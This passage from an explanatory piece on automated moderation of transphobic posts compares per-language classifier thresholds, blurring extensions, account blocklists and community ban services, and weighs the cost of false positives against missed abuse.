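Setting a separate threshold for each language can't fix a model that ranks posts badly. *KIT-TIP-NLP at MultiPride* (Ganesh HB, Ptaszynski and colleagues, 2026) reports that using different thresholds for English, Spanish and Italian raised F1 by two to five percentage points without retraining. The team chose the thresholds that worked best on labelled posts, so the gain on new posts could be smaller. Their better English entry had a macro F1 of 0.45, well below the MultiPRIDE organisers' baseline of 0.58. A small forum may also have too few labelled posts to choose a threshold with any confidence.

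### Warnings, filters and shared blocklists

A wrong decision does less damage if it affects one reader instead of everyone. Suppose a trans man installs a browser extension that blurs posts flagged by the TIDEs model, and he reads 200 posts a day, of which 4 are transphobic. At the error rates above, the extension would blur about 3 of those 4 and about 20 harmless posts. He might switch it off if it blurs that many harmless posts every day. But he can click to see any blurred post, and its author loses almost nothing. If a platform deleted the same posts, authors would lose about 20 harmless ones.

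Existing tools mostly judge accounts rather than individual posts, which makes them simpler and cruder. Shinigami Eyes, for example, marks an account regardless of what a given post is about, and leaves the post visible. Blocklists hide everything a listed account posts from the user's feed. Lameiro and colleagues describe two that the journalist Erin Reed promoted on Twitter, one with over 50,000 accounts and another with over 200,000. If, hypothetically, 5% of the longer list were mistakes, everyone who used it would stop seeing posts from over 10,000 people who had done nothing wrong, possibly including trans people who were listed because of an argument.

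These tools also depend on the platforms whose moderation failures they are meant to make up for. When X raised the price of access to its data, many automated blocklists stopped working.

Aegis protects whole communities on the streaming service Twitch and the chat service Discord. Members report people who take part in organised harassment, and Aegis permanently bans those people from the communities that use it. Communities must apply and be invited to join. Aegis is a sensible defence against raiders, who would otherwise benefit from a forum's lenient threshold, but a mistaken report can permanently exclude someone who took no part in harassment.

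New slang and new codes will defeat any fixed model or list. Lameiro and colleagues plan to work with trans users to build a browser extension based on TIDEs that lets them label transphobic posts the model misses. This could catch a joke like the one about curtains within hours, long before a company retrained its own model. But the developers would need to check the labels, because hostile users could also install the extension and mark friendly posts as transphobic.
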